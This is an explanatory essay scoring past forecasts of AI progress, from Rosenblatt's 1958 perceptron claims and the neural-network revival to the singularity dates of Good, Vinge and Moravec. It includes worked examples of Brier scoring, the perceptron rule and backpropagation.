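# How past forecasts of AI progress from reinforcement learning and neural networks fared

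## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Since the late 1950s, scientists, journalists and popular writers have told the public what learning machines would soon be able to do. Some forecast single feats, such as beating the world chess champion. Others forecast a machine as generally intelligent as a person, and a few predicted the year of a "technological singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people would make change too fast to foresee. Many of those years have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. A fair comparison requires some knowledge of the machines and some care in deciding what counts as a correct forecast.

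### The machines and the singularity

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes a number on. To train a network to recognise cats, an engineer starts with random weights and feeds in a photograph of a cat. The output might be 0.4 where the right answer is 1. A procedure then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have brought the output nearer to 1, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. After many such corrections, the network usually gives the right answer for new photographs too, though nobody has written a rule about ears or whiskers. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has been the dominant approach in AI since about 2012.

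In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a score rather than a list of right answers. The program, called an "agent", takes an action in a given situation and receives a numerical reward. Its "policy" is the rule that links situations to actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. In chess the reward may come only at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the program has to work out which of forty moves deserved the credit. One way to do this is temporal difference learning, in which the program keeps predicting the reward still to come and corrects each prediction towards the next. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, calls this the foremost contribution of Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who won the award for 2024. In self-play, the program learns by playing against a copy of itself.

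A large language model is a big neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training, and usually follow it with more training, often by reinforcement learning, to make the model useful.

"Singularity" is a looser word. The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in 1959. Once people have a machine good enough to design a better machine, they can put it to work doing so, and an "explosion" follows. Ray Kurzweil, who made the word popular, meant a smoother process, a stage in the long acceleration of technology, and he used trends in computing power to date it. The difference affects scoring, because computers that become cheaper and more capable on schedule support Kurzweil's version but do little to support Good's unless machines are doing the designing.

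### Four parts of a forecast

A forecast about AI can claim which capability will come, by what date, by what method, and with what consequence for the world. It can easily be right about some of these and wrong about others. Suppose a magazine in 1980 predicted that by 1990 a computer would name any garden plant from a photograph, that programmers would manage this by interviewing botanists and writing down their rules, and that nobody would buy a field guide again. If the program arrived in 2015 as a neural network trained on millions of labelled photographs, and bookshops still sold field guides, the magazine would have been right about the capability but wrong about the date, the method and the consequence.

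The magazine correctly forecast the capability decades ahead, though many readers in 1980 would have thought it absurd. Its date was twenty-five years early, and it was wrong about both the method and the consequence. A single mark of "right" or "wrong" would either overlook the error in method, which mattered to an investor who put money into botanical rule-writing in 1981, or give the magazine no credit for foreseeing the capability.

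There is some reason to expect real forecasts to split along similar lines. Luke Muehlhauser studied old AI predictions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, written in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In a companion study of AI timelines, he argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical means to them, because economic incentives are tied to the capability. For example, it is easier to predict how much computing a dollar will buy in twenty years than which chip design will supply it. His impression in an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, was that futurists had predicted what would prove feasible far better than educated opinion had, but had often set their dates too early and had shown little ability to foresee social consequences. He wished for a systematic survey.

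A capability can also arrive long before its consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI experts in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Because these medians are 69 years apart, a single year quoted as "when experts expect AI" is unclear unless the question is given with it.

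### The Brier score

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be judged partly by calculation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose that in 1995 a forecaster estimates the chances of a computer achieving each of three things by the end of 2000: 90% for beating the world chess champion in a match, 50% for beating the best poker professionals, and 10% for beating the best Go players. Only the chess victory happened in time, in 1997, so the forecaster's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.09.

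| Game | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Poker | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Go | 0.1 | 0 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.27, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.09. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so this forecaster did well. If the champion had won the chess match, the first gap would have been 0.81. That one confident miss would have raised the score to 1.07 / 3, or about 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% to everything.

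Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and announces *p*, the score they should expect is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*. This is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Brier scores cannot fairly compare people who answered different questions. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads to each toss of a fair coin. Weather forecasters may have better Brier scores than forecasters of rare disasters simply because weather is easier to predict. A fair comparison needs other forecasters who answered the same questions, or a baseline such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimp", which chooses at random and so would get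 half of his two-option questions right and a third of his three-option ones. Most old forecasts of AI cannot be scored this way because they came with no probabilities. The score becomes useful only with the surveys and tournaments of the 2010s, including a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

### Vague words and famous quotations

When a forecast gives no probability, how well it can be scored depends on its wording. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year is harder to score. Open Philanthropy asks whether a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that played excellent chess. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" at some time between 1971 and 1991. The decade in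 which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Even forecasts with exact numbers can be hard to score. Researchers who checked a 1967 forecast of the American population aged 14 and over found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

AI forecasters often left out the date. At a 1961 panel discussion, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" By 1967 Minsky was a little more definite, writing that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both phrases are vague, but a vague forecast can still be scored when every reasonable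 reading gives the same result, and this one missed its date on any ordinary reading of "generation" and "solved".

Some widely quoted forecasts are rarely checked against their source. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that, a few lines later, Simon predicted people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. He doubts that Simon meant machines would equal people at everything. But comparative advantage concerns what it pays to have people do, and people can have it even if machines can do every job. The context therefore doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, which had failed by 1980. It does show that he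 still expected there to be work for people.

A better-known forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach on Shakey, a robot at Stanford, which quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky immediately and vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who spent a good deal of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's claim that in 1970 he thought intelligent machines were "four to four hundred years" away is also hard to check, because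 the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. It is safest to judge Minsky by his 1967 sentence, which he did write.

Muehlhauser judges the early excitement about AI real, though often exaggerated in later accounts, and places its peak between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, for example, Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The optimism was never unanimous. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines at the adult human level within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% in more than fifty years. Muehlhauser thinks the second wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems (commercial programs that reproduced specialists' decisions in a narrow field) and hardly about human-level machines.

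### What a collection of forecasts can show

Counting many forecasts at once seems to avoid the problem of relying on single quotations. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, taking the midpoint where a forecaster gave a range. Thirty-four of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years after the forecast. The usual cynical explanation is that a forecast at this distance makes the forecaster's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support a rival suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

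The paper also gives a reason to expect predicted dates to be inaccurate. People can estimate fairly well how long hard work will take because they have finished similar work before, but they cannot predict when someone will have a new insight. Forecasters of human-level AI also get no feedback to help them improve. An argument that faster chips will lead to AI therefore needs the further premise that no new insight is required, and Armstrong and Sotala often found that premise missing.

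Their most quotable conclusion, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" appear to have been entries coded "expert authority", a label for forecasts that relied on expert intuition rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post with the same title. The forecasts were still bunched in Armstrong's recount, with 36% falling 10 to 25 years ahead. That share was 54% among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 27% among other AI researchers.

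Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that forecasts already proved wrong were spread over the years ahead much like the whole set, and inferred that recent forecasts probably shared the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. If forecasters in every decade divided evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years, the ten-year forecasts would have had the most chances to fail by any later date. The failed forecasts would therefore lean towards short ones, even though forecasters' habits had not changed. If the failed forecasts nevertheless resemble the whole set, later forecasters must have been predicting a different number of years ahead than earlier ones did.

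Collections of forecasts can also be biased toward early dates, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the hypothetical example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a researcher will log their dates, but the others have no reason to bring it up. The article also cites a real bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. Optimists are also more likely to choose a career in AI, and people in the field make most of the recorded forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic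 than the median AI researcher outside that specialty, though superior knowledge could explain some of the gap. Surveys also reach people with nothing exciting to announce, and they tend to give dates up to about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

How researchers interpret a forecast can matter as much as which forecasts they select. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", yet the midpoint rule could place their forecasts fifty years apart. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries collected in a biased way, added a few forecasts that the compilers had missed, and ended with 65.

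Muehlhauser sorted those 65 forecasts by author. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 forecasts, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser also lists 29 "others", which would bring the total to 75, so one of his counts must be off.) The searchers drew on sources close to them. They worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews and whose founders included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a member of the 1990s circle. Searchers with ties to machine-learning researchers might have found a quite different set, so Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusion from the pattern of dates, including the bunching. He had also found frequent discrepancies between what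 forecasters wrote and what later books reported, and recommended checking the collected forecasts against their original sources.

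## The perceptron and the first neural-network forecasts, 1958–1995

### The demonstration of July 1958

Newspaper forecasts about neural networks began with a Navy press conference. On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, showed reporters in Washington a program by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. The program ran on an IBM 704 and simulated a small neural network that Rosenblatt called a perceptron. Operators fed it cards marked on either the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it could tell them apart.

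The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The story ran on page 25, according to the blog essay *The machine that learned too early* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* opens with a second Times headline, from 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

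Rosenblatt made the two strangest of the six claims on the Navy's list. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying in 1958 that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. Seeing, talking and writing roughly match abilities he described in an article that summer in his laboratory's magazine (Rosenblatt, 1958). He wrote that the perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. The next stage would be a translator that took in speech in one language and produced speech or writing in another. Automatic pilots and a robot passenger that could describe new environments in space might come later still. The article doesn't mention walking, so that claim probably came from the Navy or the reporter.

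In the same article, Rosenblatt also called the theory "still in its infancy" and expected no practical applications in the immediate future. He wanted the cost of each unit to fall to a few hundredths of its level at the time, and said the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

But Rosenblatt, like the newspaper, made bold claims. In his opening paragraph, he announced the coming "birth" of a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He based this on a theorem about a perceptron whose memory traces faded over time, which he expected to sort any environment into meaningful classes by itself. His figures for the ordinary version, which did need training, were much more modest. He calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 association units, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly name a figure it had seen before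 92% of the time and a new one 85% of the time. He also admitted some limits, saying in an interview reprinted by punctum books that the perceptron was not capable of love, hope or despair.

### How a perceptron learns

The Navy also paid for a physical machine, the Mark I. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, describes it in his Edinburgh thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). It took up a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight "response units". The sensors were wired to the association units at random, and these connections never changed. All the learning took place in the connections from the association units to the response units, where electric motors turned knobs to raise or lower each weight.

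In the simulations of 1958, association units simply grew stronger with use. Rosenblatt published the method now called the perceptron rule in 1960. A response unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs *v* reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. A trainer then compares this output *o* with the right answer *t*, and each weight *w* changes by

Δ*w* = *η*(*t* − *o*)*v*

where *η* is a fixed step size between 0 and 1. If the answer is right, *t* − *o* is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and did not, the weights on its active inputs go up. If it fired wrongly, they go down.

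A toy version of the left-and-right task needs three weights: one for a mark on the left, one for a mark on the right, and a "bias" weight whose input is always 1, which acts as an adjustable threshold. The unit should output 1 for a left-marked card and 0 for a right-marked one. All the weights start at 0, the unit outputs 1 when its weighted sum is 0 or more, and *η* is 0.5.

| Card | Sum | Output | Right answer | New weights (bias, left, right) |
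|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Right | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Left | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Right | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Left | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |

After two corrections the unit gets both cards right, and the weights stop moving. Rosenblatt proved that this always happens eventually if some setting of the weights solves the task. This "convergence theorem" caused much excitement, and according to Olazaran it impressed even Marvin Minsky. *The machine that learned too early* reports that the Mark I was 99.8% accurate on squares against circles, and 100% accurate on the letters X and E after twenty examples.

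At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff found a related rule in the same year. They measured the error as the difference between the right answer and the raw sum, before applying the threshold, so larger errors produced larger corrections, whereas Rosenblatt's rule made the same size of correction for every mistake.

### Exclusive-or and the limits of one layer

The convergence theorem is no help with a task that no setting of the weights can solve, and some very simple tasks are of this kind. "Exclusive-or" means that exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ* would have to meet four conditions:

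- With both inputs off, it stays silent, so 0 < *θ*.
- With only the first on, it fires, so *w*₁ ≥ *θ*.
- With only the second on, it fires, so *w*₂ ≥ *θ*.
- With both on, it stays silent, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ*.

The second and third conditions together require *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be at least 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, the sum must be more than *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved more general results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. One concerned parity, which is whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives input from every point. In the Mark I, an association unit could receive at most 40 connections from the 400 sensors, so no amount of training would have taught the machine to compute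 the parity of a whole image.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that layered networks of threshold units could compute any logical function, including exclusive-or. For exclusive-or, one intermediate or "hidden" unit can detect whether at least one input is on, and another whether both are. The output unit then fires when only the first of these is on. Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis was full of such layered networks. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, calls the popular story that Minsky and Papert astonished the field by showing that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or a myth, and he seems to be right.

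That network is easy to design by hand, but in the 1960s nobody had a good general way to train such networks. Rosenblatt trained the last layer and left the first one random. Widrow's group trained the first layer and fixed the last, and Widrow later said that they "would have given our eye teeth" for a way to train both. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen worked through one scheme after another on squared paper, without success. Rosenblatt's programme also considered deeper networks, and a report he edited (Rosenblatt, 1963) includes a mathematical paper on four-layer perceptrons.

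### Why the field shrank

In the usual account, *Perceptrons* ended neural-network research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, says the book caused funding for neural networks to dwindle "to almost nothing". Minsky encouraged this view, saying in a 1981 profile that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert (1988), however, complained that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown much less.

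Doubts about neural networks predate the book, which makes it harder to blame the book alone for the field's decline. Nils Nilsson, who joined SRI in the early 1960s, remembered a researcher there warning him in 1961 that work on neural networks was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Michael Arbib, another researcher of the period, thought funders and computer science departments had already turned to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, by the time the book came out. The field also lost its leaders. McCulloch and Pitts died in 1969, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Widrow moved to noise filtering, where a single artificial neuron was useful, and Hoff went to Intel to work on microprocessors.

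Olazaran (1996) offers a different explanation in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. He argues that the evidence of the 1960s could be interpreted in more than one way. In his account, the view that progress with neural networks was impossible and researchers should abandon them prevailed because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a discipline with its own money and authority. He notes that researchers rewrote this official history when neural networks revived in the 1980s. Control of money mattered in a field with so few patrons. The Navy had paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, and most American federal support for AI came from the Defense Department, especially its research agency DARPA, as the National Academies note.

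Olazaran's thesis adopts the principle that one side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so can't cause it. Because the thesis starts from that principle, it can't count as evidence against a technical explanation, and there is a good one here. Minsky gave it to Olazaran in an interview that Liu quotes. He said that the story about DARPA was "just a myth" and that the trouble was that "there were no good ideas". This seems inconsistent with Minsky's claim in 1981 that the book had stopped the research.

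Most of this testimony was recalled many years later, often by people with a side to defend. It does suggest that the decline began before 1969, so the book can't have started it, though it may well have discouraged newcomers. Without the book, researchers would still have lacked a way to train hidden layers and adequate hardware. Rosenblatt's last large machine, Tobermory, had 12,000 weights and took six years to build. By the time he finished it, an ordinary digital computer could simulate such a network faster. In 1958 he had written that no digital computer could approach the perceptron "in speed and flexibility of performance", so this was one of his clearer failures as a forecaster.

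Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had judged the prospects much better. In 1963 he said that neural nets had a long-range future but would produce little that was spectacular within a decade or two. Little spectacular had happened by 1983, and although the word is vague, it is hard to think of a reading on which he was wrong. He was also right that neural nets had a long-range future. More famous forecasts of the time were too early, including some that had nothing to do with neural networks, such as Simon's 1957 chess forecast.

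### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986 through work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, provided the missing way to train hidden layers. It generalises the Widrow–Hoff rule. One obstacle had been the all-or-nothing threshold, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves a threshold unit's output unchanged and so does not show whether the change was in the right direction. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so every small change to a weight has a small, calculable effect on the error.

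Suppose that a network is learning exclusive-or. The first input is on, the second is off, and the right answer is 1. One hidden unit gives 0.6, its weight to the output unit is 0.5, and the output unit gives 0.7. The calculation runs backwards from the output:

1. The output is 0.3 too low. Multiplying this by the slope of the output unit, which for the usual smooth unit is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21, gives an error signal of 0.063.
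2. The hidden unit's share of the blame is that signal times the connecting weight times the hidden unit's own slope: 0.063 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.0076.
3. Each weight then rises by the step size times the error signal of the unit it leads to times the input it carries. With a step size of 0.5, the weight from the hidden unit to the output rises by about 0.019, and the weight from the active input to the hidden unit by about 0.004.

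Repeating these small corrections many times over all four cases usually, but not always, produces hidden units that together solve exclusive-or. Rosenblatt's guarantee applies only to a single trained layer. A network with hidden layers can settle on weights that no small change would improve, even though better weights exist. Minsky and Papert pressed this objection in a new edition of their book in 1988.

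Paul Werbos had already worked out backpropagation in the early 1970s, as a doctoral student at Harvard. He took it to Minsky, who turned him away because biologists regarded a neuron as a device that produced only ones and zeros. Werbos did not manage to publish it until 1982. Hinton also resisted it, partly because he expected it to get stuck. When he finally tried it, he did not find the pattern he expected in the weights of the hidden units and decided that the method had failed, but he then checked and found that the error was zero.

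### The revival and its promises

Hinton and his colleagues added a chapter on backpropagation to *Parallel Distributed Processing* when the two volumes, published in 1986, were almost finished. The books were mainly about human thought and gave no timetable for intelligent machines. Their boldest claim about learning was that backpropagation had answered Minsky and Papert's pessimism about networks with several layers. This has held up very well as a claim about method, although no one ever provided the guarantee that Minsky wanted.

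Journalists and officials promised more. When Naomi Freundlich wrote about "brain-style computers" for the February 1989 issue of Popular Science, more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. She described Terrence Sejnowski playing a lecture audience a tape of NETtalk, a network of 300 units and over 10,000 connections that learned to pronounce English. The tape began as babble and ended in recognisable words, and the audience applauded. Sejnowski told them that the computer had "taught itself" overnight, though it had learned by comparing each of its guesses with a correct pronunciation that people had supplied. After training on 1,000 words, it built a 20,000-word pronouncing dictionary within a week.

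The article raised the prospect of self-navigating tanks, computer loan officers and bond traders, and systems that recognise handwriting and faces. It also reported that a 1988 DARPA study had recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years. The study projected that in five years a neural network could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system. A DARPA official remarked that bees "are pretty smart compared with smart weapons". According to the study, networks of that complexity could be used for tasks such as battlefield surveillance and detecting stealth aircraft.

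The projection is hard to score because the study's "complexity" might mean the number of units (a bee has roughly a million neurons), the number of connections, or what the whole system could do. A reader in 1989 would probably have expected machines that behaved something like bees by about 1993, and none appeared. The narrower promises did better. Companies already had networks that read the numbers on cheques and verified signatures, and at Bell Labs Yann LeCun's team trained networks to read handwritten ZIP codes for the Postal Service.

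The revival stalled in the 1990s despite these successes. Smithsonian magazine attributes this to computers with too little storage and bandwidth, and Popular Science adds the shortage of data before the internet grew. Backpropagation could also weaken the error signal as it passed back through the layers. In the example above, the hidden unit's error signal was about an eighth of the output's. The slope of a smooth unit of that kind is never more than 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, a signal that passes back through ten layers shrinks to about a millionth of its size and the early layers hardly learn. By 1995 researchers could also use support vector machines, a classification method whose training cannot get stuck on a second-best solution. Deep learning's success after 2012 came with faster chips, far more data and several changes to training.

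### The 1958 list in 2026

| Expected ability | Position in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Legged robots walk, many of them under the control of neural networks | Right |
| Talk | Language models hold spoken conversations | Right |
| See | Neural networks recognise faces, objects and print | Right |
| Write | Language models write fluent prose | Right |
| Reproduce itself | Programs can copy themselves, but no machine builds another complete machine without people | Depends on the meaning |
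| Be conscious | No agreed test | Cannot be scored |

These scores cover only capability, not timing. Readers of the Times in 1958 would hardly have guessed that fluent talking and writing were some sixty years away, but the Navy gave no dates for the items on its list.

Rosenblatt's forecast was half right about method. Today's vision and language systems are networks of simple units with adjustable weights, as he expected, but they have many trained layers instead of one and run on digital computers. Most of them learned from vast amounts of human-produced material, whereas his theorem was about a machine that would form its own concepts without human help. He also underestimated learning in one respect. He thought a translating perceptron might need a conventional computer attached to it to handle grammar and syntax, but modern translation systems learn grammar from examples.

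The last two items cannot be scored. The Navy did not say what it meant by "reproduce itself". The phrase could mean copying a program, which was already trivial in 1958, or a robot that mines, manufactures and assembles its own successor, which has not happened. Rosenblatt's assembly line falls somewhere in between, and he did not say how many people would be working on it. "Conscious of its existence" could not be scored even with clearer wording. A language model can produce sentences about its own existence, but it learned from an enormous amount of human writing on that subject, so the sentences are poor evidence of whether it is conscious.

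## Singularity dates drawn from computing power, 1959–2005

### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good put dates on his forecast of an intelligence explosion and revised them over the years. Muehlhauser collected these dates from Good's writings. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989, if it came within a century at all. He estimated that the brain would cost perhaps $100 million, and thought that nobody would need to work once the explosion began.

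In 1962 he named a single year, 1978. He thought the main difficulty was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a much larger budget would probably produce the equivalent of a baby, and a few per cent more would produce a baby Newton. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

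Good's best-known statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. Good spent over twenty pages on "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that fire together, so he was thinking about brain-like machines as well as logical ones. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

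The last of those dates passed in 2004 with no such machine close to being built. His argument about what would follow is harder to judge, because it starts from a machine that nobody had built. It is also incomplete, because a machine that designs better than any person can improve its own design, but each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. An explosion requires the improvements to stay the same size or to arrive faster, and people still dispute whether any such process has begun.

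### Vinge's window

Good's dates were guesses about how long a piece of research would take. By the 1990s, forecasters could extend a long record of falling computer prices. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) relied on that record. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

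Vinge described four ways it could happen: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines had agreed that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, a range of 2002 to 2032 that is almost the same as Vinge's window.

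Vinge was more careful about software than his range of dates suggests. He thought that writing it would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", and that self-aware machines would then arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Some at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If they were right and he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and people would have some very powerful machines but nothing would ever become self-aware.

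The early 2000s brought a partial version of this. Individual processors nearly stopped getting faster in the middle of the decade, but manufacturers put more and more of them side by side, an arrangement that turned out to suit neural networks very well. Vinge's window runs until 2030, so as of 2026 his date could still prove right. The human era, which he expected to end shortly afterwards, has not ended yet. His milder suggestions have held up best. He urged researchers to work on interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and he thought most people vastly underestimated the internet.

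### Moravec's calculation

Most people at the 1992 workshop accepted the estimate of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives its most careful version. Moravec used the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nervous tissue. Computer vision programs already did a similar job, so he could count the instructions they used.

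1. The retina sends the brain about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second. Engineers call this 1,000 MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should be worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

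Moravec then extended a graph of how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. The amount had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. The extended graph reached 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and he predicted that home computers would have that much power "before 2030". He chose $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough sooner, but thought their owners would have better uses for them.

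Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or about one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little, because Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed only that much to win.

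In a short memoir, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his own figures had changed.

| When | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about twenty years |
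| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

The first two dates depended on governments paying for a crash programme, which they didn't do. Between the two books, Moravec switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, because brain neurons are mostly bigger than retinal ones, and this raised his target tenfold. He also cut the price tenfold, so his forecast now required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. The date hardly moved, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

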